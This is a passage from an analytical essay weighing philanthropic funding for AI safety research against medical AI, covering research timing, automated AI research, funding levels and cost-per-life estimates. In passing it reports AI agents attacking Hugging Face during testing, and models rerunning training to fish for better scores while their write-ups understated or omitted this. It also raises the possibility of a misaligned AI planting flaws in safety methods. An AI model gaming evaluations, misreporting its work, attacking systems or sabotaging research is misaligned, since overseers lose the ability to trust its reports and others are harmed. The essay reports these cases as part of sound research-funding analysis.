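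Someone also has to hold the system back. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that any lead is only a few months. A pause of that length would cover phase 2a and perhaps part of 2b.

The model also assumes that all the danger from AI itself comes at the moment of launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. If a much more capable system did something similar, the weeks in which researchers hoped to learn the most would also be dangerous, and researchers would need reliable ways to contain the system before they started testing it.

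Bostrom then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose researchers think a system's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 95%. If it passes one test, they can be about 95% sure that the lower figure is right. If the two possibilities are instead 10% and 20%, a pass raises their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%. Such tests can therefore catch terrible systems but give little information about moderately dangerous ones. Researchers can start developing better tests on today's models, which would make phase 2 more useful.

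### How much research AI can already do

How much a safety funder would save by waiting depends on how soon AI can do research well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their methods with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

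GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully, which would reduce the work it saves.

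Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper and still could not fully match its result. So the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out. This was only one task, though, and they might have done better on another.

Other tests support the same conclusion. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which AI agents wrote two papers on research questions that people had already worked on. The original researchers graded both papers and rejected them. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. Human researchers may also be unable to reach a perfect score, so this result does not mean the model is less than a third as good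 as they are.

A funder should not expect these limits to last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

AI has done better at alignment research, at least where success can be scored. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

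Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, take this as a sign that automating such research is already practical. They say that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so cheap AI researchers would be welcome. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not carry over to production. The agents had worked with small models, and their method may not suit larger ones.

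*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later study, had more success. It set Claude agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The winning methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

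Safety research can also be superseded. A funder who pays people to make today's models less sycophantic is in much the same position as one who pays for a medical chatbot, because AI will probably soon do either job for far less money.

### Cheaper research may still come too late

AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up the development of more powerful, and so more dangerous, systems. If it made all AI research ten times as fast, safety researchers could do five years' work in six months, but developers could also make five years' progress towards more powerful systems in that time. Waiting for the faster tools gives safety an advantage only if the tools speed up safety research more than development, or if developers put a larger share of their AI researchers on safety.

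Some parts of safety research will probably speed up less than others. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the slowest part of a project limits how fast the whole project can go. For example, if people still have to do a fifth of the work, speeding up the rest 100 times makes the whole project less than five times as fast.

Checking the results may be the hardest part of safety research to hand over to AI. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, so they didn't have to rely on an agent's own report that a fix worked. They say an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are harder to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, because people with flawed judgement may not notice its mistakes. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the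 same study, Anthropic concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

Medicine is better protected than AI safety against bad research by AI. If an AI designs a drug that does not work, the trial fails and researchers try another. But if an AI produces a flawed method for controlling superintelligence, people may discover the flaw only after they have released the system. The AI that produced the method might even be misaligned and have left the flaw in on purpose. People therefore need to know how to judge AI's safety research before they rely on it, and they cannot safely leave the AI to work out how.

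### Work that has to start early

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that direct research on a particular danger often gains from waiting, because people cannot see a distant threat clearly and may work on the wrong problem. But he argued that other work is worth more if done early, such as setting the direction of a field before it is hard to change, improving one's own abilities, and recruiting people who later recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost years.

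Ord suggested concentrating on direction, skills and growth for a decade and doing more direct research afterwards. That decade has now passed, so by his reasoning the balance should have shifted towards direct research, especially for anyone who expects advanced AI by the early 2030s.

Training people takes years, no matter how much money a funder has. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish in the early 2030s. Organisations also need time to hire staff and earn trust. METR and Redwood could send three people to investigate OpenAI's agents because both groups already existed and had independent funding. If their donors had waited for the attack on Hugging Face before paying to set them up, OpenAI would have had to find other investigators or investigate alone.

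Research on existing models can also yield lessons that remain useful after those models are replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic states how Claude should act and why.

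Few people will still be using those models in 2030, so the improvements will be worth little by then. The researchers' findings about how good behaviour spreads from one situation to another may still be useful, and they could not have made them without models to train. But the findings may not hold for far more capable systems, and Lindsey's team found that alignment training often generalises poorly even in current ones.

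### How fast a safety funder should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for weighing these considerations. In the model, one funder controls all the money a community of donors has set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much on influence over AI development, and how much to invest for later. Research and influence both raise the chance that advanced AI goes well, and money does the most good when success is neither hopeless nor almost certain.

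They tentatively conclude that the funder should spend at least 5% of its capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimate that actual spending at the time was no more than 3%. The table gives the approximate yearly rates they recommend for 2022 to 2030, depending on when the funder expects advanced AI and how hard it is to make safe.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
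|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if advanced AI is near, but slower spending if it is further off, presumably because the funder then needs time to build up enough money to make a difference. Mowshowitz presumed that the OpenAI Foundation would give about $12 billion to AI resilience. At these rates, it would spend between $600 million and $4.2 billion of that in the first year. By June 2026, the foundation had announced a little over $130 million.

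The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model also dates from October 2022 and assumes that the funder's money is growing by 20% a year at first. More than half of the wealth behind the estimated budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. Timing also matters less than the wide range of rates suggests, because the best schedule is generally only 5% to 15% better than spending whatever the money earns each year.

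A bigger weakness for a funder considering waiting is that the model hardly allows for AI speeding up safety research. Its closest equivalent to Bostrom's phase 2 is a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows that advanced AI is coming and can pay for last-minute work. In one version, the funder spends 20% of its money during a final year, which makes the expected outcome 56% better than with no alarm. The prospect of an alarm also means that the funder should spend more beforehand.

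A simpler calculation with partly invented numbers shows why a funder might spend a lot now even if it expects research to become much cheaper. Cook and Corlouer assume that the research a funder gets in a year grows with spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling the budget adds only 23%. Suppose AI will soon make safety research ten times cheaper, but there is only a 50% chance that the funder can use it before the danger arrives. Ten times as much work produces about twice the results (10^0.3), but half the time the saved money achieves nothing, so the funder can expect about the same amount of research whether it spends everything now or saves everything. If it spends half now and saves half, it can expect about 62% more than under either plan.

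Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) as a rough research note. The note compares how much difference extra effort would make if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the earliest case, the risk of an AI takeover is higher and few other people will have had time to respond, so a good researcher might reduce that risk by more.

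Waiting gives money and expertise time to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism movement, which has long supported AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow two- to sixfold. A slower approach to advanced AI might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems with human-level research ability while people can still control them.

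Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover probably matters most if full automation comes within two to ten years. People who can do the work themselves have the most influence if it comes near the start of that range, while funders have the most if it comes near the end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This gives a skilled researcher good reason to start now and a very large funder some reason to keep a reserve. But Forethought leaves aside how likely each date is, and a funder who is confident that AI research will be automated by 2027 should not save for 2035. A reserve also doesn't free any money for medicine, since the funder still means to spend it on safety.

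### What a missed deadline costs

Better AI will make some work in both fields obsolete, but finishing late is usually much worse for safety research. In the earlier example of a medical project whose tools double in speed every year, waiting a year delayed the result by only three and a half months, from 2.2 years to 2.5. If a safety project took equally long and the dangerous system arrived after 2.3 years, a team that started immediately would be ready, but one that waited a year would finish too late.

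The difference is smaller if people can recover from the first serious failure. Investigators learned a good deal from the attack on Hugging Face, and their findings may help prevent a worse one. Late safety research would be similarly useful after any disaster that left people able to act on it. It would be useless only after an irreversible catastrophe, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely such a catastrophe is.

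Medical work has deadlines too. A drug that arrives in 2028 cannot help someone who died in 2027, and researchers cannot go back for blood samples they failed to collect. But the drug can still help people who fall ill in 2028. If the small foundation puts off its eye screening from 2027 to 2030, the 40 people it would have helped may go blind, but the same money can still save the sight of at least 40 others. By contrast, the university team's tests for hidden intentions will help nobody if the team finishes them after a model with such intentions has killed everyone.

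## What an extra dollar adds on each side

A deadline is a good reason to fund safety research early, but how much the next dollar achieves depends on how much others already spend, whether anyone is free to do the extra work, and how far that work would reduce the risk. Similar factors matter in medicine, where a donor may also end up paying for something a company would have bought anyway.

### What each side already gets

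Donors are on course to more than triple their spending on AI safety in 2026. The entries in *ai safety funder bulletin*, a list posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

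These totals are rough. The list counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Its $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation seems to cover the whole resilience programme, most of which is not safety research. Many of the grants run for several years, so recipients will not spend all of the 2026 money in 2026. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of safety and puts 2025 funding at only $220 million.

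The laboratories may spend more than all the donors together, but they do not publish comparable figures. According to the newsletter The Counterfactual, most senior machine-learning researchers who work on making AI more capable earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. If the laboratories employ 1,000 safety researchers at that rate, which is only a guess, salaries alone cost them $500 million to $1 billion a year.

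Spending on medical AI is even harder to add up, because companies and governments rarely report it separately from other medical research. The table therefore mixes AI spending with much broader budgets.

| Who pays | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Donors, 2025 | about $550 million | AI safety |
| Donors, 2026 (expected) | about $1.8 billion | AI safety and some wider resilience work |
| UK government, announced October 2026 | £120 million | The AI Security Institute |
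| Investors in Isomorphic Labs, November 2026 | $5 billion | AI drug design at one company |
| US National Cancer Institute, 2025 | $7.2 billion | Cancer research of all kinds |
| Drug companies worldwide | more than $200 billion a year | Drug research of all kinds |

The medical side also has large donors. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled reference that warrants some caution, says the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has moved from broad social causes to biomedical research with AI and plans to spend at least $10 billion over a decade.

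Medicine gets far more money than AI safety, and medical AI probably does too. Isomorphic raised nearly three times as much in one funding round as donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. This makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that an extra dollar adds more in safety.

### Where companies will pay for medicine anyway

The safety-first commenter under Mowshowitz's post expected companies to fund medical AI because it will be very profitable. This is largely right for drugs that a company can patent and sell in rich countries. Takeda did not need a donor to pay for its trials of zasocitinib, and a $100 million foundation grant to Isomorphic would add 2% to what investors have just provided.

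The claim is less reliable for AI in clinics. Coefficient Giving commissioned *AI for Health* (Dickson, Kudmowa and Leow, 2026) from the research group Rethink Priorities. The review lists 258 organisations that use AI in health care and examines where donors are needed. The table gives its judgements for the six uses it covers most closely.

| Use of AI | Need for donors | Likely health benefit per dollar |
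|---|---|---|
| Spotting disease outbreaks | High | High |
| Helping clinicians make decisions | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Detecting fake or substandard medicines | Medium | Moderate |
| Saving clinicians' time | Medium | Low to medium |
| Helping with diagnosis | Low to medium | High, especially in poorer countries |
| Changing patients' behaviour | Low | Low |

Companies sell plenty of diagnostic tools in rich countries, so donors are useful mainly where patients and clinics cannot pay. Only about a third of the organisations that use the most advanced AI operate in low- and middle-income countries, although Dickson and colleagues found the most promising projects there. Their rough estimates of benefit per dollar varied more than a thousandfold between projects. A health funder's choice of project may therefore matter as much as the choice between health and AI safety.

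The small foundation's eye screening may therefore be one of the better things to fund in medical AI, if nobody else would pay for it.

Companies also have little reason to pay for open datasets, which help their competitors as much as themselves, or for work on the unpatented treatments and diseases of the poor discussed earlier. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes a proposal for donors to develop and roll out new vaccines for the world's poorest people. Drug companies are unlikely to do that at the same scale unless they are paid to.

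Companies will also pay for some safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research and applied biomedical research in-house because both have commercial value as well as a public benefit. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files, so a donor who pays to make agents more obedient may be funding work the laboratories would do anyway. A company has much less reason to pay outsiders to investigate its failures, or to spend enough on preventing a catastrophe whose victims would nearly all be people with no connection to it.

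### Can safety research use more money?

Safety research may now lack people more than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The Counterfactual argues that the field, with a few thousand people, cannot absorb billions of dollars in research funding, and estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate safety grants. It proposes spending the first billions on films, advertising and lobbying for AI regulation, which may be worthwhile but are not safety research.

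If each researcher costs $1 million a year, another $1 billion would pay for 1,000 of them, enough to expand a field of perhaps 3,000 people by a third. A safety group that hires from another safety group adds nothing to the total, so most of the recruits would have to come from universities or from teams that make AI more capable.

AI safety research has absorbed more funding than one might expect. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and made about three times as many grants, and one of its grantmakers thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. The team had apparently been short of people to assess proposals rather than of good proposals. In 2026 the organisation approved its largest safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment group led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research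 over two years, partly because of work like the Hugging Face investigation.

Some of this money buys computing power, which does not need recruiting, and AI agents may soon turn more of it into research.

If the diminishing returns in Cook and Corlouer's model hold for the whole field, the rise in funding for safety research from $550 million to $1.8 billion buys only about 43% more research, and the next dollar buys less than half as much as it did in 2025. Arguments that safety research is neglected therefore overstate the case if they rely on 2024 figures.

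*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, assumes that developers build safety knowledge with the same computing power that advances the technology. So a laboratory that moves processors to safety research learns more about safety and also slows its own progress towards dangerous systems. A foundation that rents processors for safety researchers mostly gets just the added safety knowledge.

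### New money from AI companies

The shortage of money could ease further, because people who got rich from AI have promised to give away much of their wealth. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board can add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set level. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that 5% would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion.

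Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares are worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), but the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand in anticipation of donations.

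It is unclear how much of this will go to safety research. The only use for the fund that Anthropic discusses in any detail is helping workers harmed by AI. The founders can give to whatever they like.

PierreChuzeville estimated how much money might reach AI safety. In the model's main scenario, $6.84 billion a year is available from 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in the first year and cannot use all of it until 2033. The estimate of capacity already looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That comparison is not exact, because its grants cover more than the model does and often last several years. Still, it is reasonable to worry that money will arrive faster than the field can absorb it, and Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts the same problem across philanthropy.

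If billions of dollars for safety are waiting for people who can use them, a health grant takes very little away from safety, because the same money would have gone unspent there too. The opportunity cost of medical AI would then be mainly other health work. However, those billions have not arrived yet, and safety groups need time to hire and plan before they do. Coefficient Giving therefore thinks that money a group receives today is worth more than money it receives in two years.

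Health could absorb much more money. GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply, directed $427 million in 2025 and expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate that AI wealth will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, and argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively.

### How much should a country spend?

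Economists have tried to work out how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, starting from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Officials estimate this value from surveys and from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, then use it to decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

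Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the idea to AI. He assumes that someone will build advanced AI regardless, and that it carries a single risk of killing everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. During that period people can spend part of their income on reducing the risk and consume the rest. They should keep adding to safety spending until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point,

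safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would reduce a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. The value of life is $10 million divided by what an average American consumes in a year, $56,000, which gives about 180. So the ratio is

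0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Jones then allows for diminishing returns to spending. In his baseline, spending can affect only half of the 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that portion. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

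He also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, the best level in the baseline model falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Stanford's business school reports that Jones favours spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026).

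But the baseline seems to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000 in lost consumption. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of safety work but only one year of its cost. When all ten years of cost are included, the optimal spending from the same equations is zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at 5% and 15.8% at 10%. The 8.1% average presumably has the same problem.

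The case for very large spending therefore depends on a risk higher than Jones's cautious 1%. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and his conclusion still holds if one accepts those figures. Correcting the simple formula in the same way lowers the recommended spending from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year. For the United States, that would still be about $56 billion a year, some 30 times what donors worldwide expect to give in 2026.

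In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a different argument that also doesn't rely on the value of future generations. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

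That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million at the bottom of its range, which makes the lives saved worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if we count only the benefit to them. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

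This argument is sounder than Jones's baseline but less specific to AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to defences against pandemics. The package includes prototype vaccines, so a government that adopted it would also fund a good deal of medicine.

### A life for $10 million or for $5,000

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper in the online forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). A reader objected that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than Jones's $10 million. A programme that passes Jones's test could therefore save far fewer people than the same money spent on malaria.

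The $5,000 figure is about right. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates the average cost of saving a life, for grants made between 2022 and 2024, at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies and $5,500 for mosquito nets. These estimates are also rough, and GiveWell (2017) warns that they rest partly on limited data and informed guesses. In 2011 GiveWell found errors that had made an influential estimate published by other researchers wrong by a factor of about 100.

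Impatient_Longtermist agreed with the objection but thought Jones was answering a different question. Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, so he valued American lives the way American officials do. This is a good reply for governments. The US Department of Transportation pays millions of dollars to prevent a death on American roads, and if it stopped, it would not send the money to Nigeria. The reply doesn't work for a foundation, which can send its money there.

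A foundation can't save an unlimited number of lives at $5,000 each. GiveWell expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026 and hopes to reach several times that. A donor with $25 billion to spend would soon have to pay more for each life, although probably still far less than $10 million.

The objection that mosquito nets save more lives than safety research applies to medical AI too. The hypothetical drug from earlier prevents 50,000 deaths a year. If developing it costs $2.6 billion, including failures, and starting early brings it to patients eight years sooner, the early start saves 400,000 lives at $6,500 each. That is nearly as good as the nets' cost per life saved, but only if advanced AI would not have produced an equally good drug sooner and no company would have paid for this one.

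### The break-even point

The calculation below estimates how much $1 billion of safety research would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save as many people, in expectation, as $1 billion of health spending. It is only an illustration, and it counts only the 8.3 billion people alive today.

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. That is 0.0024% of everyone alive, so $1 billion of safety research would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points to save as many people in expectation.

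| Cost of saving a life through health spending | People saved by $1 billion | Equivalent cut in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 0.0024 |
| $50,000 | 20,000 | 0.00024 |
| $500,000 | 2,000 | 0.000024 |
| $10 million | 100 | 0.0000012 |

Counting years of life instead of lives makes the standard somewhat harder for safety research to meet. A young child saved from malaria may live another 60 years, compared with about 40 for the average person alive today. This difference raises the first figure to about 0.0036.

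All these reductions are tiny, and people who think the risk is high often feel sure that $1 billion would achieve that much. If the risk is 10%, the money would have to remove only about one part in 4,000 of it, but if the risk is 0.1%, it would have to remove one part in 40, which is a lot to expect from one year's funding.

The right row depends on what the health money would buy. The first row fits a donor who would otherwise give to GiveWell's charities. For a donor choosing between safety research and a typical medical AI project in a rich country, $50,000 or even $500,000 may be more realistic, and safety research would then need to achieve much less to match the health spending.

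### How much risk does the money remove?

Few people have published estimates of how much risk $1 billion of safety work removes, and none of the estimates is based on measurement. The table compares the estimates implied by two of the papers above with the break-even figure.

| Basis | Cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, for the first $1 billion | 0.00001 |
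| Shulman and Thornley's minimum | 0.00025 |
| Shulman and Thornley's preferred guess | 0.00125 |
| Needed to match health charities at $5,000 a life | 0.0024 |

Jones's figure is so low because he assumes it would take a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, to halve the removable part of the risk. He offers no evidence for this assumption and varies it widely in his simulations. With a 10% risk instead of 1%, his figure would be ten times higher.

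Shulman and Thornley defend their minimum by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether their package of measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be. But most of the package is not AI safety, and the catastrophes include ones that some people would survive. If each catastrophe killed exactly five billion people, the package would save a life for about $80,000 at their minimum and $16,000 at their preferred guess. Either figure is excellent value for a government, though poor value compared with mosquito nets. These figures are averages for the whole package, and the AI research in it could be much better or worse value than the rest.

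Some effective altruists have suggested figures around 0.01 points per $1 billion, which would make safety research about four times as good as the health charities. Others have assumed that grants for reducing existential risk are 10 to 100 times as good as health grants and worked backwards to the implied risk reduction, so their figures can't be used to show that safety grants are better.

The estimates therefore differ about a thousandfold, and the break-even figure falls inside the range. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which tries to estimate the value of safety work to people alive today, also finds that the result depends heavily on this one guess. GiveWell's estimates may be wrong too, but researchers can count how many children died in villages with and without nets, while no similar count can show whether a safety grant prevented a catastrophe.

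*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews the possible methods and calls randomised trials of risk reduction impossible, natural experiments unlikely and direct estimates only a "maybe". It recommends measuring intermediate results instead. For example, the university team that wants to test whether models hide their intentions could first try its tests on models that other researchers have secretly trained to hide theirs. If the tests caught nine out of ten, the small foundation would know that its $1 million had bought tests that work on today's models, but it would still have to guess how much they lower the chance of extinction.
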